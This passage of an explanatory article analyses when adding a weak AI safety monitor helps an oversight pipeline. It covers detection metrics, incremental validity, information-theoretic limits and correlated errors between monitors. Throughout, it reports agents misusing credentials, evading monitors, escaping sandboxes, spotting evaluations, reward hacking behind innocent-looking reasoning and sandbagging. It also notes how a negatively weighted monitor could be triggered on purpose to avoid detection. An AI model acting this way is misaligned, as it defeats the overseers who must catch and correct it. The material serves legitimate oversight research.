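# When adding a weak safety monitor improves or degrades an AI oversight pipeline

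## What safety monitors do and how their errors are counted

A safety monitor is an automatic check that scores or flags an AI system's actions by how likely they are to be harmful or against instructions. AI developers run monitors over agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by writing and running code, browsing the web and operating other software, mostly with nobody watching each step. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do what they intended, so they monitor it and try to intervene when it goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies how well this works. In the typical arrangement, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a second frontier model reviews the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them, in addition to ordinary security and network monitoring.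 Such monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use inside their own companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026).

No monitor catches everything, so developers run several at once and usually have another they could add. This extra monitor is often weak, meaning it does better than chance but misses many harmful cases or flags many harmless ones. It still provides some information, but whether adding it helps depends on the whole oversight pipeline, which consists of the monitors, the rule that combines their scores, the alarm threshold, the reviewer and the response.

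### From a task to a response

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing. The agent writes out its reasoning, opens log files, runs commands and edits a script, and logging software records all of it. During the task, the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it without authorisation to switch off an access control.

Each monitor turns part of this record into a score. A monitor that reads the commands might score the session at 0.8 out of 1, while another that reads the reasoning might give it 0.3, because the agent wrote only that it was restoring access to the backup folder. A combining rule turns the two scores into one, for example by taking the higher score or the average. The threshold determines whether the combined score sets off an alarm. An average of 0.55 sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. A reviewer, who may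 be a person or a slower and more expensive model, examines the sessions that set off an alarm and judges whether something is really wrong. The pipeline or the people running it then respond by letting the agent carry on, blocking the command, undoing the change, withdrawing the password or stopping the run.

Large developers use several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal system (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

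Flagging, reviewing and stopping a run all take time, and the monitor's share of that time can be small. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it. A faster monitor could have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes.

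Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, is more worried about the agent transcripts that all monitors depend on. An agent that can alter its transcript can defeat every monitor at once. Rein therefore wants developers to treat transcripts as untrusted input and to protect the systems that store and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

### Three kinds of monitor

A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Current models write this reasoning before they answer or act, and their training favours reasoning that helps them reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain the steps that led to the action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared what monitors could infer from the reasoning with what they could infer from actions and final outputs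 alone. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting.

The reasoning can also mislead. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A CoT monitor that reads a fluent explanation of why such an action is harmless has little reason to raise its score unless it checks the explanation against the facts.

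A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Developers train it to distinguish activations from examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. It does not rely on the model's written output, but what it detects depends on those examples. Frontier safety systems now use probes, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, which covers two such systems, one of them from Google DeepMind. Both target misuse, where users seek help with something dangerous. A probe trained to recognise malicious requests may not react to an agent that exceeds its instructions unprompted. According to the digest, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, might also change the activations in a way that lets the model evade the probe. Neither system addresses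 this risk.

A behavioural check tests what the model did: its tool calls, its outputs, or its responses to situations that testers planted to tempt it. Actions are harder to fake than explanations, since an agent can't switch off an access control without taking that action at some point. But a model that recognises a planted situation as a test can behave well until the test ends. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists this among the pressures already visible in frontier models, and the experts disagreed about whether evidence from planted situations means much. In one later AISI test, run before the model's release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

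### Counting errors

Take nine finished tasks that researchers have already sorted by hand into four harmful and five harmless. A monitor scores the harmful ones 90, 70, 60 and 40, and the harmless ones 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. With the threshold at 55, it flags three of the four harmful tasks. Its detection rate, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless tasks, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 20%. (Statisticians call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.)

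The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both change with the threshold. At a threshold of 35, the same monitor detects all four harmful tasks but flags two of the five harmless ones. At 85, it has no false alarms but detects only one of the four harmful tasks. A detection rate is therefore almost useless without the matching false-alarm rate, since any monitor can reach 100% detection by flagging everything.

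AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. The nine tasks make 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. The harmful task with a score of 90 ranks above all five harmless ones, those with scores of 70 and 60 rank above four each, and the one with a score of 40 ranks above three. The harmful task therefore ranks higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC counts all pairs equally, including pairs of low-scoring tasks that no reviewer would look at.

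The likelihood ratio measures how much a single result should change the estimated odds of harm. It is how many times more often that result occurs in harmful cases than in harmless ones. At the threshold of 55, a flag occurs in 75% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3.75. The absence of a flag occurs in 25% of harmful cases and 80% of harmless ones, so its ratio is about 0.31. Multiplying the prior odds of harm by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If the prior odds were 1 to 10, a flag raises them to 3.75 to 10, and the absence of a flag lowers them to about 0.31 to 10.

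Those earlier odds come from the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Among the nine tasks it is four in nine, or 44%, which is far higher than anyone expects in real use. Researchers deliberately include many harmful cases in their test sets because they need them to measure the detection rate precisely. This doesn't distort the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because each is calculated within one class of cases, harmful or harmless. But it does make a flag much more likely to be correct in a test than in deployment.

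### How good monitors are in late 2026

Published detection rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study in which AISI tested a retired monitor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and read both the actions and the reasoning of an agent. The agent had 30 tasks in setting up cloud infrastructure, and secret instructions to also do something harmful, such as disabling two-factor authentication, without being caught. Against attacks from standard prompting, the monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of the successful harmful actions. When the researchers optimised the attacks and changed nothing else, it missed up to 23%. A detection rate therefore measures how a monitor performs against a particular set of attacks, and nobody knows which set the next real incident will resemble.

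AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI describes it as depending on both the monitor and the agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. One such property is the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had managed only six-minute ones, approximately. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands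 of words.

AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figure isn't a miss rate as defined above, because the denominator includes failed attempts. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

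In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully degrade monitorability. A year later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, though the researchers call their measures imperfect proxies. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) concludes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that inspect activations have therefore become more urgent.

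Present monitors are still useful. AISI judged in May that existing techniques largely work for today's systems, and Rein says the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But AISI thinks new methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses, so developers who want to add a monitor will often have to choose among weak ones.

### Two monitors and 100,000 tasks

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. A company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.1%. Monitor A is already in place, and the company is considering adding monitor B.

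| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 70 | 8 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, if the monitor gives only a flag | 0.845 | 0.675 |

(A bare flag leaves many pairs of tasks tied, and a tie counts as half a win. The AUROC is then the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless tasks that the monitor leaves alone.)

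B is worse than A on every line but better than chance, because its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, whereas the two rates would be equal for a monitor that flagged tasks at random. The company could ask whether adding B improves the ranking of cases, the pipeline's decisions, or the outcomes. B could improve one of these without improving the others.

B improves the ranking if a score that uses both monitors places harmful tasks above harmless ones more often than A's score alone. This depends on B's incremental validity, which is how much B improves prediction beyond the measures already in use. B's own AUROC doesn't measure this, because B may only duplicate information A already provides. A misses 30 of the 100 harmful tasks. B detects 40, which could include all 30 of A's misses or none of them.

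A monitor's ranking affects decisions only through which tasks score above the threshold. If reviewers have time for only the 1,000 highest-scoring tasks, moving a harmful task from 40,000th place to 20,000th improves the AUROC but doesn't change which tasks they review. The effect of adding B also depends on how the monitors' alarms are combined. If either monitor can raise an alarm by itself, B adds any new detections it makes, but also false alarms from a pool of almost 5,000 harmless tasks.

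Outcomes are the harm the company prevents, weighed against the work it interrupts and the hours its reviewers spend. A correct alarm prevents no harm if the response comes after the damage. Adding B may also change how people in the pipeline act. For example, a reviewer who has closed many false alarms from B may then close a true one from A, and the company loses a case it would have caught with A alone.

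## How much new information a second monitor can add

Monitor B flags 40% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones, but these rates don't determine how much B would add to monitor A. Suppose B is a noisy copy of A. It flags about 55% of the tasks that A flags and about 4.5% of the rest, choosing at random within each group. B would still have the same overall rates, and anyone who tested it alone would conclude that it works. But among the tasks that A doesn't flag, B would flag harmful and harmless ones at the same rate, so its flag would not change the odds of harm.

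Suppose instead that B also flags 40% of the harmful tasks that A misses and 5% of the harmless tasks that A leaves alone. A leaves 30 harmful and 98,901 harmless tasks unflagged, so the odds that one of these tasks is harmful are about 1 to 3,300. A flag from B raises the odds to 12 to 4,945, or about 1 to 410. B would get the same results in both cases if tested alone, so only a test of A and B together can distinguish the two cases.

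### A valid test that adds nothing

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, because they could always give a client one more questionnaire. In 1963 Lee Sechrest proposed that a test for practical use should not only predict better than chance but also improve on predictions from information that is easy to get anyway, such as a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Ideally it would also improve on simpler and cheaper tests. Sechrest called this incremental validity (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003, *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*).

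Hunsley and Meyer illustrate how two tests can overlap. Test A explains 15% of the variation in some outcome and test B explains 20%, but together they explain only 24%. B is the better test, but it adds only 9 percentage points to A because the other 11 of its 20 points duplicate what A already provides. Whether those 9 points are worth having depends on what B costs.

The same calculation works with correlations. If r(Y,A) and r(Y,B) are the correlations of the two tests with the outcome, and r(A,B) is their correlation with each other, then B adds

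(r(Y,B) − r(Y,A) × r(A,B)) / √(1 − r(A,B)²)

If monitor A correlates at 0.7 with the outcome and at 0.6 with monitor B, then B can correlate at 0.42 with the outcome and still add nothing. Conversely, a measure that is useless alone can add something by correcting another's errors. For example, if A gives long transcripts higher scores for no good reason, subtracting the influence of length would improve A's score even if length doesn't predict harm at all. B's own AUROC can therefore overstate or understate how much it adds to A.

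In psychological assessment, a second measure sometimes adds useful information and sometimes does not. In a study by Watkins and Glutting that Hunsley and Meyer describe, children's average scores on the parts of an IQ test predicted their reading and mathematics. The spread of a child's scores added nothing significant, but the pattern of high and low scores did add something. In a 1984 review of clinical assessment, Garb found that giving clinicians videotapes of interviews produced no gain if they already had the transcripts. In hiring, tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance, and adding a work sample, where applicants do part of the actual job, raises the correlation to 0.63.

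These figures may not hold in other settings. Later textbooks warned that incremental validity depends on the base rate, and that even a valid test usually adds very little for very rare events. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that, with common statistical methods, unreliable measurements can also make a test appear to add information when it doesn't. In 1959, Paul Meehl had also asked that better prediction lead to better treatment.

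### When free information cannot hurt

An extra test costs time and money, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, those costs aside, an ideal decision-maker should never expect to do worse by looking at the evidence before choosing. They can still make the choice they would have made without it, and they will switch only if the evidence favours another one.

Suppose a task has a 10% chance of being harmful given A's result. A review carries a loss of 1 unit and always prevents the harm, while a harmful task that nobody reviews carries a loss of 8 units. Without B, the best choice is to skip the review, for an expected loss of 0.8 units. If B's usual rates hold for such tasks, B flags 8.5% of them, and a flag raises the chance of harm to 47%, which justifies a review. Skipping the review is still best for tasks B doesn't flag. The expected loss falls to about 0.57 units. If a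 missed harm carried a loss of only 1.5 units, a flag would not justify a review, so adding B would leave the expected loss unchanged.

The mathematician David Blackwell showed more generally in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first. Someone with the results of both A and B can recover A's result by ignoring B, so the pair is never worse than A alone.

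Both proofs rest on assumptions that real oversight pipelines break:

- The information is free. In a pipeline, B uses computing power, delays tasks and takes up reviewers' time.
- The decision-maker knows how often each combination of results occurs in harmful and in harmless cases. Developers have to estimate this from tests with attacks of their own choosing.
- The decision-maker updates correctly and then picks the best action. Pipelines follow fixed rules, and a rule that raises an alarm whenever either monitor flags a task cannot ignore B when B's flag means little.
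- Looking doesn't change what there is to see. An agent may act or write differently because of B, especially if its training penalises whatever B flags.
- One decision-maker does everything. In a company, the people who set the threshold, review the alarms and stop the runs may all be different, and they may not trust B equally.

If B makes a pipeline worse, then, at least one of these assumptions has failed. B's weakness alone can't explain it.

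### A limit on the gain

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to CoT monitors and also derives an upper limit. In the paper's model, an agent reads a prompt X, writes a chain of thought Z, and then produces a final output or action O. The overseer wants to know some property Y, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Y depends only on X and O.

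They compare two ideal monitors, one that reads only the prompt and one that reads both the prompt and the reasoning. Each knows exactly how the agent tends to behave and names the most probable value of Y. The gain from the reasoning, δ, is the difference in accuracy between them, where accuracy is the share of cases a monitor gets right. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X))

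I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information between the property Y and the reasoning Z, given the prompt X. It measures how much, on average, the reasoning changes the probabilities that an ideal monitor would assign to Y from the prompt alone. If the reasoning never changes them, both the term and the gain are zero.

The lower limit is zero because an ideal monitor can always keep its original guess, which is also the reason behind Good's result. The upper limit comes from how much reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's expected accuracy on a case, which is the probability of its best guess. That probability can't rise by more than the total change in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this total change in terms of the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

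The proof works for any signal, so X can stand for everything the overseer already knows and Z for a flag from monitor B. For example, half the tasks in a test set might be harmful, with nothing in X to help identify which. Guessing is then right 50% of the time, and using B's flag raises this to 67.5%. The mutual information is about 0.097 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), which limits the gain to 44 percentage points under the formula. The actual gain is 17.5 points. Low mutual information therefore rules out a large gain, but the gain can still be small when mutual information is high.

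Accuracy is also a less useful measure when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, answering "harmless" every time is right in 99.9% of cases. A task that B flags is still much more likely to be harmless than harmful, so even an ideal monitor would still answer "harmless", and δ would be zero. The flag could still help reviewers decide which tasks to look at first.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a lot about its output without revealing anything about harm. The agent that repairs the nightly backup may write at length about which log files to open. This makes its commands easier to predict but doesn't show whether it has permission to use the administrator's password. Anwar and colleagues prove that some link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for a gain.

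### What keeps real monitors below the ideal

Anwar and colleagues identify two errors that make a real monitor less accurate than an ideal one. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting, from the reasoning, what the agent will do. It is large if, for example, the agent hides its plans in innocent-looking text. The elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging the action itself. A monitor might correctly predict which command the agent will run and still fail to classify the command as harmful. If ε is the sum of the two errors (measured as average divergences between the monitor's probabilities and the true ones), the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

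The information gap and elicitation error have different remedies. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap, because the model predicts its own behaviour perfectly. Reducing elicitation error takes a more capable monitor, more computing time or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, since current models are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning. They cite monitors that accepted misleading justifications or followed instructions planted in the text they were reading.

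With errors like these, the lower limit of zero no longer holds, because a monitor can do worse with the reasoning than without it. Anwar and colleagues trained an agent, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. Another copy of the model served as the monitor, reading the prompt and the reasoning and judging whether the solution was genuine. By the end of training, the agent exploited the flaw in 99% of its answers while writing what looked like honest mathematics. The monitor was right in 32% of cases, whereas one that always answered "cheating" would have been right in about 99%. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for getting past the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%.

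Training can therefore remove information from the reasoning or put it back, even when the task stays the same. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, cheating fell to about 1% and the monitor's accuracy rose to 94%, even though the agent still earned a reward for passing the monitor. The same method worked less well when the agent had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The monitor's accuracy on that task reached only 51%.

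A reader would not have noticed from the style of the text that information was missing. In the Lean experiment without the added reward, another model rated the agent's reasoning 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only about 1 out of 4 for how completely it covered the steps to the answer.

### Why a probe can help anyway

An agent's network computes its activations from the text it has read and written so far. Anyone with the complete text and the network's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it computes, could repeat the computation and get the same activations. The conditional information in a probe is therefore zero for an ideal monitor with the text and the weights, because that monitor could work out anything the probe detects.

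OpenAI found that monitors did far better with access to written reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, the reasoning adds nothing for an ideal monitor that has read the prompt and the output, because the harmful property depends only on those two. The relevant information may be easier to decode from the reasoning than from the output, a likely cause of the improvement that Anwar and colleagues acknowledge their analysis leaves out.

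Ease of decoding matters because real monitors have limited computing power. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them from the product alone may take impractically long. A text monitor is usually a different model that reads the transcript once and forms its own judgment, and it doesn't rerun the agent's network. If that network has already computed and represented that a command exceeds the agent's permissions, a probe may be able to detect this with little more than a weighted sum. Xu and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such "usable" information, which, unlike ordinary information, can increase through processing.

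Few real monitors have everything the ceiling assumes. A text monitor may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or a transcript the agent has altered. It also has no access to the weights, which leaves uncertainty about what sort of agent it is monitoring. Activations may show, for example, a habit from training that hasn't yet appeared in the text.

A probe adds less new information when the text monitor beside it is stronger, and more when the agent writes down less of its thinking.

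### Reasoning, actions or both

OpenAI's 2025 study tested real monitors on an agent, o4-mini. The monitors saw only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or all of its messages. They generally performed better with more time to think, and they improved faster when they could see the reasoning. This fits the idea that the reasoning contains information that a monitor can extract with more effort.

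The study scores monitors by g-mean², the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone. Monitor A would score 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69, and monitor B would score 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. A monitor that flags everything gets zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.25. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing test sets, but for the same reason a monitor with a good score can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms. Like AUROC, it describes one monitor at a time. If a monitor that sees only the reasoning outscores one that sees only the actions, the reasoning is the better single source. Measuring what the reasoning adds to the actions requires comparing a monitor that sees only the actions with one that sees both.

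How much a monitor can gain from reading the agent's reasoning also depends on the question it has to answer. In some of OpenAI's tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the agent's code cheats, which an ideal reader could determine from the code alone. In others, the monitor has to judge why the agent gave its answer. For example, the researchers might put a hint into the prompt and ask whether the agent relied on it. The answer alone can't settle this, because the agent might have chosen the same option without the hint.

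Such a test can't yield an ordinary detection rate, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint influenced. Suppose an agent picks a certain option in 80% of runs with the hint and in 20% without it. The hint must then have influenced at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers that picked the option, or 75%. If a monitor finds signs of the hint in the reasoning behind 60% of all hinted answers that picked the option, it scores 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8.

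This method is sensitive to noise when the hint has little effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that such noise caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. The test was for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, but the model had mostly stopped doing this, so the monitor had almost nothing left to detect. The researchers now use separate samples to select cases and to score them.

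Developers can sometimes get more information from the agent itself, without adding another monitor. OpenAI's researchers asked agents follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and showed the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitorability, mainly for agents that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's reply, without the reasoning. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute.

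### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

According to Guan and colleagues, monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor can't understand it. Missing information is sometimes harmless. If an agent skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that knows the answer can still follow the work. It is harder for the monitor to fill the gap when the agent omits the real reason for its decision.

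Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that such omissions are mostly a problem on easy tasks, where the agent can reach its answer without writing anything and then invent a justification. If the agent needs written reasoning to reach the answer, a monitor should be able to see what mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found exceptions in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient, with ten possible diagnoses. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model, Qwen3-8B, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

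They then removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with the fact and 1,000 without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. Another language model checked the written reasoning and found that it almost never used these facts beyond listing them.

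One possible explanation is that the model does the necessary work in writing and adds the effect of the patient's sex separately at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without the fact, kept it fixed up to the point where the model settled on an answer, and only then added the fact to the prompt. The patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence therefore passes through the reasoning, or through the internal state that goes with it, without being stated as a reason.

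A CoT monitor that looks for stated reasons will miss an influence like this. A probe might do better, because the model's internal state could contain the influence even when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. The evidence comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often a frontier agent would leave out a harmful motive. Bürger and colleagues also expect the reasoning to become monitorable again if an influence takes many consecutive steps to work out, which a complicated plan to evade oversight might well require.

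## When monitors make the same mistakes

In most real pairs of monitors, the second falls somewhere between a noisy copy of the first and a fully independent check. Two language models that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes. Both may flag an agent that uses an administrator's password with permission, and both may miss one that uses it without permission but gives a fluent excuse. When two monitors tend to be wrong on the same cases, their errors are correlated, which limits how much the second monitor helps. One can calculate the size of this effect under a few simplifying assumptions.

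### The best separation from two scores

Suppose each monitor gives every task a continuous score. Scores for harmless tasks follow a bell curve, and scores for harmful tasks follow another bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The monitor's separation d is the size of this shift in standard deviations.

Monitor A's 1% false-alarm rate puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. A detects 70% of harmful tasks at that threshold, so the harmful average is another 0.52 standard deviations higher, and d(A) is about 2.85. Monitor B's 5% false-alarm rate puts its threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless average. B detects 40% of harmful tasks, so the harmful average is 0.25 standard deviations below the threshold, and d(B) is about 1.39.

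The calculation also uses ρ, the correlation between the two monitors' scores among harmless tasks, and assumes it is the same among harmful tasks. The correlation across all tasks is a different number. In a balanced test set, two good monitors' scores correlate simply because both monitors score harmful tasks higher. In ordinary logs, almost every task is harmless, so a correlation calculated from them shows whether the monitors share false alarms but almost nothing about whether they share misses.

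To find what B adds, subtract from B's score the part that A's score already predicts, which is ρ times A's score. Within each class, the remainder is uncorrelated with A. It separates harmful from harmless tasks by d(B) − ρ × d(A), and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The squared separations of uncorrelated bell-curve scores add up, so the best possible combination has

d² = d(A)² + (d(B) − ρ × d(A))² / (1 − ρ²)

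which is the same as

d² = (d(A)² + d(B)² − 2ρ × d(A) × d(B)) / (1 − ρ²)

B's contribution is a square, so it can't be negative, which agrees with Good's result about free information. It is zero when ρ = d(B)/d(A), here about 0.49. At that correlation, B performs exactly as well as a noisy copy of A would.

| Correlation ρ | Best weight for B, if A's weight is 1 | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
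|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 70% |
| 0.49 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | 71% |
| 0.8 | −0.51 | 81% |

Anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, B adds at most about two percentage points, or two more of the company's 100 harmful tasks.

A second measure can add little even when it is fully independent of the first. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, considered CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects about 18% of cancers two years before symptoms. Adding an uncorrelated second marker would raise this to about 28% if the marker were as good as CA-125, but to only 21% if it had an AUROC of 0.6.

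### Why a very high correlation can help

Detection improves again once the correlation passes 0.49 because the weight on B is negative. When the two scores share most of their noise, B measures the noise in A. Subtracting part of B then improves A's score, just as subtracting the influence of transcript length can.

This requires knowing the correlation accurately. Suppose a developer estimates ρ at 0.8 and scores tasks by A − 0.51 × B, expecting 81% detection. If the correlation in deployment is 0.5, detection falls to about 56%, below the 70% that A achieves alone, even if the developer resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. A negative weight also means that a flag from B makes a task look safer, so an agent that discovered this could set off B on purpose to avoid detection.

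The opposite mistake is probably more common. A developer who assumes independence would give B a weight of 0.49. If ρ is also 0.49, the best weight for B is zero, and using 0.49 instead reduces detection from 70% to about 64%. Bansal and Pepe likewise warn that a combination with the wrong weights can do worse than the first marker alone.

Bansal and Pepe also tested whether one could find useful combinations in real data. The data covered 2,100 antibodies measured in 70 people with colon cancer and 70 without. In each of 100 repetitions, they took 100 of the antibodies and searched for good pairs using data from 70 of these people. One strategy tried only pairs of the ten antibodies that did best alone, while the other tried every pair, including those with antibodies that looked weak. On the remaining people, the wider search's top pair beat the narrower search's only 22% of the time.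 When they enlarged the data 50-fold by copying it with tiny random changes, the wider search won 89% of the time. But this probably put near-copies of the same people into both the training and the test data, which would make the wider search look better than it is.

In simulated data with only 500 subjects, the wider search found a pair of scores with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the narrow search. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.95 in both training and testing. A developer can't count on two separate monitors having a correlation that high or that stable. The correlation among their misses also has to be estimated from realistic harmful cases, which are scarce.

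### A limit on many monitors

If one extra monitor adds little, a developer might try ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied what happens as someone consults more and more sources whose errors are correlated. Suppose J sources estimate the same quantity, all equally precise, and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. Averaging them reduces the error variance to (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J of what one source would have. With n independent sources, the fraction would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the J sources are worth:

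n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As the number of sources J grows, the equivalent number of independent sources n approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is because averaging removes the errors specific to each source but not the errors they all share. At a correlation of 0.25, any number of sources is equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, and at 0.5, fewer than two.

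Under the bell-curve assumptions, the same n applies to monitors, and J equally good monitors together have √n times the separation of one. Five independent monitors of B's quality would match A. If their scores correlated at 0.2, matching A would take 21. Above a correlation of about 0.24, no number of monitors would match A.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, models each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of the available cues plus noise. It finds that correlation between the cues is central to correlation between the experts, since experts who weight the evidence differently will still agree if it all points the same way. Two CoT monitors that read the same misleading explanation are in a similar position. A probe gets different cues, so its errors may be more independent, but this would need to be measured.

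In this model, noise also lowers the correlation between experts. Two noisy experts can therefore look diverse even if neither catches anything the other misses.

### How similar language models' errors are

Most of the measurements come from models answering questions or acting as judges, who grade or compare other models' answers. A judge's job resembles a monitor's, since both read a text and give a verdict.

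*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It uses 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on another. Pairs agreed 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

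Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also doesn't apply directly to monitors. Two monitors that both fail to flag a harmful task have automatically made the same mistake, so the relevant measure is how often they fail on the same tasks. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, but only 2 points higher when both models came from the same company.

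Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest excess possible:

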